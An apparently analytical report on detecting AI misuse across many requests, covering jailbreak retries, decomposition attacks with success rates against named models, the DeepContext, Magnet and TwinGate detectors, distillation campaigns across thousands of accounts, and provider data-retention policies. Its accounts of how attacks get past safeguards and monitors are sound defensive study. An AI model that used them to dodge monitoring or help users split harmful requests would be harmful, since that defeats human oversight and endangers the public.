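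These refusals concerned what ChatGPT could do rather than what was safe, and the sample is small. But the first student's log contains a refusal, a rewording and an answer, and a program that records only the outcomes would record a successful jailbreak the same way. A provider would have to read the messages to see that the student had asked for something different.

People have a reason to try again after a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people rated correct answers, false answers and refusals on a five-point scale. They rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated those as less accurate than correct ones. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when two of the 18 responses were refusals, but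 made no significant difference when four were. The refusals were about lack of knowledge, and participants could not retry, so the study measured their dissatisfaction but not what they would have done about it.

Dissatisfaction may not distinguish honest users from malicious ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 480 people a mixture of harmless and malicious motives for asking questions, and collected 3,840 ratings of the responses. The assigned motive hardly affected the ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched the participant's expectations. This suggests that an angry message after a refusal is weak evidence of intent, although people pretending to have bad intentions may not react like people who really have them.

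The same experiment found that vague, general answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. If providers adopt this approach, everyone's logs will contain fewer refusals, and a test that sorts responses only into refusals and answers will misclassify anything in between. It would subtract 0.90 each time an attacker got a deliberately unhelpful answer. Partial answers are already common, making up about 16% of the responses that Weidener and colleagues collected.

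None of these studies shows how many honest users reword a request three, ten or forty times after a safety refusal. A provider needs that number to calculate a likelihood ratio for persistence. The provider could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of all users who got refusals, including those who were never flagged.

### What users say about their purpose

A provider has to infer intent from refusals, but users sometimes state it directly. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for classic jokes. The request seems harmless if the user is collecting them for a coffee-table book, but less so if the user wants to rework them to offend people. Zheng and colleagues kept only pairs of motives that at least five of six reviewers classified as the researchers had intended, so a stated purpose can make people agree about an otherwise ambiguous request.

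A stated harmful purpose is usually much stronger evidence than a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 2% of attackers openly state a harmful purpose, compared with one in 100,000 honest users, who might be joking or writing fiction. The likelihood ratio is 2,000. If one in 10,000 users is an attacker, a user who states a harmful purpose has about a 17% chance of being one. If the user also shows the earlier pattern of refusals, with its ratio of 500, the probability rises to 99%, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent. That assumption is plausible, because a faulty filter that refuses an honest biologist ten times doesn't make the biologist announce a plan to poison someone.

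Statements of good purpose are much weaker evidence, because attackers can make them too. Honest people often explain themselves after a refusal. If half of them claim a suitable profession at that point, and half of attackers do too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim isn't evidence for or against the user. It would be a mistake to use the rate among honest users in general. If only a tenth of them mention a profession, the ratio would be 5, and a biologist would look more suspicious for explaining why they wanted to know.

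Conflicting explanations are more revealing. The user who kept asking about one bank's login page said the information was for a novel, then for an exam, then that the bank had ordered the work. An honest person might have any one of these reasons, but few people would need the same information for all three. The provider can see the conflict only if it kept the earlier messages, not just a count of refusals.

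How long a statement should count depends on what the user asks next. If someone writes that they want to get into an ex-partner's email, a question about resetting passwords looks suspicious an hour later, and probably a week later too, but a request for a soup recipe looks no more suspicious than it would from anyone else. A single suspicion score can't capture this difference because it applies equally to every later request.

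## Can misuse be seen when it is spread over innocent-looking requests or many accounts?

Someone planning a surprise party might ask when a train arrives, how many people fit in a small flat, and how to keep a cake cold. None of these questions mentions a party. A person who saw all three might still guess the plan, but would have no reason to after seeing only one.

In decomposition, someone splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. If the splitting works, the log contains no run of refusals and no near-duplicate requests, and the requests don't need to arrive at machine speed. The provider can no longer look for attempts to get past the safeguards and has to work out what the combined answers would let the person do.

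Misuse spread over innocent-looking requests can be hard to see even with the whole history. Brown and colleagues cite people who used language models for help with cover letters and interview questions to get remote jobs under false identities. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and the false identity need not appear in any request.

Brown and colleagues also present the Las Vegas bombing as a case of decomposition. The press reports they quote list some of what the man asked ChatGPT but don't show that he split up his questions to avoid a refusal. He may have asked about each thing when he wanted to know it. Researchers usually make test data by having a program split a harmful request, and the result may not resemble the questions of someone who isn't hiding anything. The man's questions also look more alarming now that we know what he did, and we can't tell from this case how many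 harmless people asked ChatGPT similar things.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

Splitting a task is worthwhile only if the attacker couldn't get the answer more easily elsewhere. Brown and colleagues therefore measure misuse uplift, the advantage that a strong, guarded model gives over a weak model with no safeguards:

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is a set of harmful questions, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share that the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone.

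To measure this, the researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong and strong models refuse. They started with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, but the Claude models they tested almost never refused these. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite them into 4,800 questions that were more dangerous, and kept the 4,042 to which three strong, compliant models gave the same answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Removing the ones that weak models could usually answer left 50 questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement between models instead of an expert to check the answers, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

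In the attack, a small model without safeguards splits each question, sends the pieces to the strong model, and combines the answers. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly with this attack, with direct asking, and with PAIR, the automated search that rewords a prompt after each failure.

| Strong model | Asked directly | PAIR | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 50.6% |
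| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 82.0% |

The small model alone did about as well as random guessing. Decomposition helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly. It did slightly worse than PAIR against Gemini, which refused much less. These models are old, but the pattern suggests that better refusals will lead attackers to shift from rewording requests to splitting them up, which leaves less evidence.

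Splitting the questions into smaller ones still left some refusals in this experiment. With an earlier version of the attack, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. Most of the rest were presumably refusals, so a provider that counted refusals might have noticed these attackers. An attacker who split the questions more skilfully would probably get fewer refusals.

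### Following one conversation

The easiest history to follow is a single conversation. Some attacks begin with harmless questions and move towards a forbidden subject so gradually that no single message stands out. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector for this kind of drift, built at the company Highflame. It converts the user's message at turn $t$ into an embedding $e_t$ and uses it to update a running summary $h_t$ of the conversation:

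$$h_t=\mathrm{RNN}(h_{t-1},e_t)$$

The detector uses a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one item at a time. A classifier then judges the summary of the conversation and the newest message together. The detector doesn't have to reread the conversation at every turn, so it needs only about 19 milliseconds per message.

The researchers tested it on 210 jailbreak conversations and 800 harmless ones. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 86% of its flags were correct (its precision). A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

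$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other detectors. It flagged jailbreak conversations after 4.24 turns on average, and the typical jailbreak conversation had seven turns.

These figures imply that it flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Jailbreaks made up a fifth of the test conversations. If they made up only one in 1,000, about 2% of the flags would be correct. Some of the false flags were on technical conversations in which a model was calling software functions. Such conversations are common in business use.

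The test used public datasets rather than a provider's traffic. Of the 800 harmless conversations, 200 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chats that Zeng and colleagues audited, and the rest from datasets for training models. Half of the jailbreaks came from automated attacks.

The study also shows that more history doesn't always improve detection. Llama Guard 4, an ordinary safety classifier, scored 0.51 on the last five turns alone and 0.42 on the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless turns diluted the suspicious ones.

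### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Dilution gets worse when a provider looks at everything a user has sent over weeks. Brown and colleagues address this with a system that scores each prompt separately for how harmful it looks and keeps only the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. Whenever a new query arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful. If it decides they are, the system denies all later requests.

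The researchers report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Model making the decision | Single prompts | User's 30 worst prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

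Even the 0.76 depended on training Llama Guard with examples of the same attack. Without that training, its AUC was 0.60 for pieces of split questions and 0.71 for jailbreaks. The history helped the larger model much more, probably because that model was better at detecting what the stored prompts had in common.

An AUC of 0.86 is less impressive when attackers are rare. If the scores of honest users and attackers follow two bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest users would catch about 21% of attackers at an AUC of 0.86 and 6% at an AUC of 0.71. If the provider can tolerate flagging only 0.1% of honest users, those shares fall to about 6% and 1%.

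The researchers built each artificial user in this test from 10 to 400 queries, taking harmless queries from split-up WMDP questions and harmful ones from split-up versions of questions that models refused. Telling attackers from harmless users here is harder than telling an attacker from someone who wants recipes, because both groups ask technical questions about related subjects. But the groups differ in whether a model would have refused the original question, not in why it was asked, so a vaccine researcher who asked the kind of question models refuse would count as an attacker.

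Precision fell as the share of harmless queries in an attacker's history grew. Suppose an account has sent 400 prompts, ten of which are harmful. With an AUC of 0.76 for single prompts, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so on average about 94 of the 390 harmless prompts will score higher than a given harmful one. The store holds only 30 prompts, so most of the harmful ones will probably be left out. Real users' harmless prompts may be easier to tell from harmful ones than those in the test, since a request for a soup recipe should score far lower than a question about bacteria.

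### Tracking what a user has collected

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a detector should track capability separately from intent. By capability they mean the usable things a model has produced for someone, such as a working web page. A user can give any reason for a request, but it is harder to disguise what the model produced.

They first measured how much it helps an attacker to split a harmful project across several prompts. The two test projects were a phishing kit, which steals passwords through fake emails and login pages, and an improvised incendiary weapon. They gave the steps to nine models in 1,080 runs and counted a run as successful if it earned at least half the points on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the steps came in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step had a new conversation.

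Results differed a lot between models. Splitting made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon. Scoring with the checklist was also too lenient. In about a fifth of the phishing runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got points for having no "demo" label on its login page or email, although it had produced neither.

Magnet starts from lists that experts write, each containing the parts someone would need for a particular kind of attack. After session $j$, a language model reads only what the assistant produced and marks each part as present (1) or absent (0), which gives a row of digits $v_j$. The user's inventory $V$ combines the rows from all $n$ sessions:

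$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\cdots\lor v_n$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so a part counts as present if it appeared in any session. Suppose the phishing list has three parts: a page that collects passwords, an email template, and hosting instructions. One session produces the page, giving $(1,0,0)$, and another produces the email, giving $(0,1,0)$. The inventory is then $(1,1,0)$, and fifty sessions about cooking would leave it unchanged. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of any list.

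Because parts never leave the inventory, it can also fill up through years of honest work. A web developer might build a login page for one client, write a password-reset email for another, and get help with hosting for a third. A security trainer who sends fake phishing emails to a company's staff would collect the full set on purpose. The inventory shows what a person could now do, but the provider needs other evidence to judge what they intend. Isak and Dressman also want providers to keep capability and intent as separate signals.

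They compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its other two figures. Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Assuming half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more of them than the detector that used the 20 most suspicious messages. In another test, Magnet's recall fell less than the other detector's when the researchers filled the history with many copies of one attack session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

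The attack sessions came from the researchers' own program. The harmless material came from real WildChat chats and apparently also from failed attack attempts. Again assuming an even split, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag 75 of the 100 attackers among a million users, along with roughly 36,000 honest people. The false-alarm rate could be lower for ordinary users, since some of the six may have been failed attackers, and it could be higher for web developers.

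Magnet's lists also limit it to finding attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and the study covered only two kinds of attack.

### Finding fragments without knowing who sent them

Magnet and the detector by Brown and colleagues both assume that all of a person's queries come from one account. *TwinGate* instead searches everyone's queries together, without information about who sent them.

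A provider couldn't do this by giving all its users a single Magnet inventory, because millions of users would soon fill it by producing, between them, every part on every list. A pooled detector therefore needs a way to tell which queries belong together. Ordinary embeddings don't help much, because they would place the train, the flat and the cake far apart.

*TwinGate* trains an encoder on harmful requests that programs have split into pieces. The training moves pieces of the same request close together and pushes harmless queries away from them. It never pulls harmless queries towards each other, because tight groups of them would cause false matches. The training data also includes each original request, to give its unrelated-looking pieces something in common.

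If $z_t$ is the encoder's output for the current query, the detector finds the most similar earlier one:

$$m_t=\max_{j<t}\; z_t\cdot z_j$$

It blocks the query if $m_t$ is above a threshold. One related query in the history is enough, whereas the picture detector by Chen and colleagues needed 50 similar ones. A split task may have only a few pieces, so waiting for more related queries can let it through. When the developers required three related queries instead of one, the share of harmful tasks caught fell from 77% to 51%. When they required only one, the first block came on average at position 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

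Popular harmless requests could also be mistaken for related pieces of a harmful task. To prevent this, *TwinGate* first uses an ordinary encoder to check whether a query means nearly the same as an earlier one and, if so, reuses the earlier verdict. Thousands of people can then ask for a translation of the same sentence without being flagged as a group. But if the detector wrongly blocks the first person to ask something, it will also block everyone who asks it later, until the stored verdict expires.

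*TwinGate* blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A detector that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10% at a similar recall. The developers also ran an automated attack, which succeeded about 99% of the time without *TwinGate* and 9% with it. The success rate never exceeded 18%, even when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked.

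None of the 3.62 million test requests came from a provider's logs. The harmful ones came from 8,681 tasks in public safety benchmarks, which programs split into smaller requests. The harmless ones came from public datasets, and the developers discarded any that a safety classifier judged unsafe. That would remove many honest questions from virologists and security engineers, the people most likely to ask something resembling a piece of an attack. The false positive rate for these users could be much higher than 0.2%. Even at 0.2%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 2,000 of them.

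### One account's history or everyone's

| Situation | History of one account | Pooled history |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens a new account | The record starts again | Earlier queries still count |
| Many customers share an account | Their queries look like one person's | The account makes no difference |
| Strangers ask related questions | Their records stay separate | The detector may connect them |

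A pooled history still works when an attacker switches accounts, but a match in it is weak evidence about any particular person. Suppose an attacker has asked two of the three questions needed for a harmful project, and a stranger then asks the third for an innocent reason. *TwinGate* may block the stranger. Losing one answer does little harm compared with a serious danger, but it would be unreasonable to ban the stranger because of what someone else asked.

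Account history is better evidence against a person, as long as one person uses the account. But it can miss someone who spreads their requests over several accounts. With Magnet, for example, if a project has six parts and the detector flags any account with three, it will flag a user halfway through collecting all six on one account, but miss a user who collects two on each of three accounts.

Linking the three accounts would restore the full inventory without adding millions of strangers' queries. *TwinGate* objects that attackers can easily avoid being identified by account or internet address. Isak and Dressman propose looking for things harder to spread across accounts, such as payment cards and devices, but didn't test this. The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from a different kind of misuse.

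### Campaigns run through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often do it with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

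A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, a request any business might make. It became suspicious because variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Distillation differs from the split-up projects that *TwinGate* is meant to detect. The prompts repeat, so anyone who compares accounts can see the campaign, and each answer is valuable training data by itself. Anthropic's success against distillation shows that a provider can link accounts, but not that it could recognise a dangerous project split among them.

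Several kinds of evidence connected the accounts, none of which requires judging a prompt to be harmful. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In other campaigns, it used internet addresses and information attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The MiniMax campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model.

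Later campaigns were larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a letter to US senators, Anthropic linked almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba's AI lab. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Dividing the published number of exchanges by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how active the accounts were.

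| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | almost 25,000 | 28 million | about 25 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

Accounts varied around these averages, and some may have been active for only part of the period. Still, a person could easily send six messages a day, and 860 a day is ordinary for an app. A rule based on each account's volume would have missed many of these accounts or flagged many honest ones.

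Banning accounts one at a time also achieves little against large networks. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Chen and colleagues estimated that one adapted attack on their picture detector would use up about 97 accounts, so this network had enough accounts for 200 such attacks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

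### When the link is real but the user is not one person

A group of connected accounts, or even a single account, can serve several different customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used the account for about an hour to write a grant application for research on pox viruses. If Anthropic had treated the account as a single person, it would have included the other customers' questions in that researcher's history.

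Some people in these records didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One customer was an engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model to help build an internal system for a state-owned company. The accounts carrying these requests were fraudulent, but the engineer had done nothing to deceive Anthropic. A provider can therefore have good grounds for closing such a network while knowing very little about the people whose requests passed through it.

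In other cases, even a complete set of conversations may not reveal the harm. Anthropic describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Anthropic says that no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. The developer's documents offered more evidence, because they described a feature that changed the app's appearance while app stores were reviewing it. Recognising the fraud required knowing how the studio presented the apps to its customers.

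A campaign can also extend beyond one provider. A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reports that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their distillation requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers. It recommends that these businesses compare their observations, because each may see only a small part of the pattern.

The advisory also tells providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company. These signals would help providers choose which accounts to investigate. But a start-up whose app became popular on its first day could show all of them, so providers would still need to find out who their customers were.

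## What may a provider remember about its users?

To connect a customer's requests over several weeks, a provider has to store something about them. Until June 2026, many businesses had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which Anthropic or OpenAI did not keep their prompts and outputs after answering. Banks, hospitals and law firms like these contracts because nobody can steal or demand text that the provider has not kept.

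In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had not kept their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

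Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the history a provider needs to check a request against earlier ones. Classifiers still screen each request as it arrives, but they cannot connect a hundred rewordings of the same refused request.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began storing every prompt and output from both models for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) calls this "a huge adjustment" and warns business customers that the rule overrides zero data retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A company could keep those terms only by staying on other Claude models. Consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

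Anthropic said it needed the data to find misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples were best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Forrester adds that Anthropic wanted to reduce false positives and promised not to train new models on the data.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

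Under this exception, false positives reduce users' privacy. Suppose an app collects five false flags a day, as in the earlier example. If the provider kept each flagged query for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 3,650 harmless queries, compared with 150 if it deleted them after 30 days.

Forrester also called safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts", and pointed out that a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government used a 30-day window too. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, since the order concerned sharing models before release, not customers' prompts. The more ordinary risk is that a court can order a company to hand over whatever it has stored.

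### Why businesses objected

Many companies declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests because the questions would have ended up in Anthropic's logs. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

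Anthropic acknowledged the problem early, writing in its June statement on the government's suspension of Fable 5 that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". An August risk report said the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

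Anthropic later said customers had told it that businesses must notify their own clients and update their contracts when they let another company store their data. Many businesses also operate under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers are not among the staff a bank has trained and cleared to review such material. The customers said they generally understood the need for monitoring, and many already monitored their own employees. They mostly objected to Anthropic holding the data and reading it.

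### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would find misuse across many requests while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls the system Private Safety Processing (PSP). In Channel Insider's example of what PSP should catch, someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

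OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on September 22. The consultancy Convective summarised OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence for a ZDR customer:

1. The customer sends a request, and the usual automated checks judge it on its own.
2. If a safety classifier refers the exchange, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to cloud storage that the customer owns. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
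3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock it.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer.
6. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose to share them with OpenAI.

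A text can therefore exist for 30 days under an arrangement called zero retention. This is consistent if the promise is only that OpenAI keeps no copy, but many customers may have thought they were buying a stronger promise.

DeepLearning.AI's article objects that "our employees can't see it" is different from "our systems can't see it". Wherever a prompt is stored, software has to decrypt it before examining it, so the customer must trust the software to send back only what the company promises. Hardware can help through remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to outsiders which program it is running. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses this method in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, software updates and trust boundaries among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because a customer who has verified one version of the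 program has to verify the next one too.

PSP also stores only the exchanges that a classifier refers and a sample of the rest. It should collect plenty of evidence about a best-of-N attack that keeps triggering classifiers, but it may collect very little about a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests. Suppose that sampling selects 5% of exchanges at random (an invented figure) and that the project takes six requests, none of which a classifier refers. PSP would have only about a 3% chance of storing two or more of them.

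### Anthropic's partial reversal

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic confirmed the change at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS lets a customer keep its activity data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

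The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, while DeepLearning.AI's article says the 30-day requirement will remain. If a customer could delete everything after an hour, the monitoring would have hardly any history to use.

Before Anthropic's announcement, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said the dispute was over how much original text a provider needs besides its alerts. Gogia told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer (CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026)). EFS moves Anthropic close to OpenAI's position.

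Sending flags to the customer works well for stolen credentials because a bank, for example, can find out much faster than Anthropic whether an unusual burst of requests came from its own engineers. But if the customer is the attacker, the flag warns the suspect. Providers reduce this risk by offering these arrangements only to approved customers, which should exclude most of the fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems also still apply.

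An employee may see the arrangement differently from the employer. If a biologist at a drug company rewords a refused question ten times, EFS could alert the company's security team. The team is better able to confirm that the work is legitimate, but it can also discipline or dismiss the biologist, which Anthropic can't.

### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule remains the default, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, although Willing's headline says the company dropped the requirement. Anthropic offers some eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models for internal business applications until they can move to EFS. It can change or withdraw this offer, which doesn't cover the Mythos models. In late November, Anthropic's policy page still said the company was introducing EFS.

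According to OpenAI's API documentation from the same month, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can have zero data retention (ZDR), with or without PSP, and are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers, after notifying them in writing, so its public commitment to ZDR is not absolute. It can then apply one of two other arrangements. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure, but its staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI can impose when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers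 flag.

| Arrangement | Text in storage | Location | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, default | Everything, for at least 30 days | Anthropic or a cloud partner | Approved reviewers, mainly after a flag |
| Fable 5.2, temporary ZDR | None | None | Nobody at Anthropic |
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Flagged and sampled exchanges, for 30 days | Customer | Customer's staff |
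| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged and sampled exchanges | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

As an exception to all its arrangements, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it, because US law requires providers to report such material.

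Where the data is kept also depends on who sells the model. When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. When it buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic handles the data. Microsoft's customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, so a company that has zero data retention needs a second subscription to use Fable under the default rule.

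An answer on the Microsoft Q&A forum says that ZDR for OpenAI's models on Azure requires approval through a process called Modified Abuse Monitoring, and is typically available only to large customers with a managed contract. Some features also need storage for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI keeps conversations created through one part of its API until the customer deletes them, and doesn't offer ZDR for that part. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft stores the examples that customers upload to train custom models, and customers can delete these examples at any time.

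Private individuals have much less choice. OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved API customers, and Anthropic's temporary offer is for organisations. Someone who discusses an illness with Claude on a personal plan can't buy the protection a hospital gets when its staff discuss the same illness.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This includes a chat log linked to someone's account, as well as any embedding, fingerprint or risk score the provider can link to that person.

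Willing writes that regulated firms could not adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That overstates the law, because the GDPR doesn't forbid 30-day storage as such and covers a company's secret source code only if the code contains personal data. A hospital whose prompts contain patient records has a much better argument, because the GDPR places extra restrictions on health data.

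Article 5's principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in an incompatible way. A provider that stores prompts to detect cyberattacks can't simply reuse them for advertising. It's less clear whether a stated purpose of "safety" would cover searching the same prompts for signs that a competitor is copying the model, so a provider that wants to do this should say so in advance.

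Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. If a provider could detect the same attacks from fingerprints, it would struggle to justify storing full conversations. Storage limitation applies the same idea to time. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the provider has to explain why it needs 30 instead of 7 or 90. Longer storage helps most against slow searches. At 20 attempts a day, a one-day history contains 20 attempts and a 30-day history 600. Against a program that sends thousands of attempts an hour, one day is usually enough.

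Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

A single refused answer clearly falls short of this, but a ban is a harder case. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after automated fraud signals. The court found that losing the account affected the drivers significantly and that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who loses access to a coding model in the middle of a contract is in a somewhat similar position. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and can open an account with another company the same day probably isn't. On this reading,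 a ban could fall under Article 22 for one user but not another, and the provider often wouldn't know how much a ban would affect a particular user.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human reviews it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employee who bans an account after seeing only "cybersecurity, high severity" might likewise be relying almost entirely on the software. The ruling matters less for PSP's current customers, which are companies, because Article 22 protects individuals. It would matter more if a provider used the same design for consumers.

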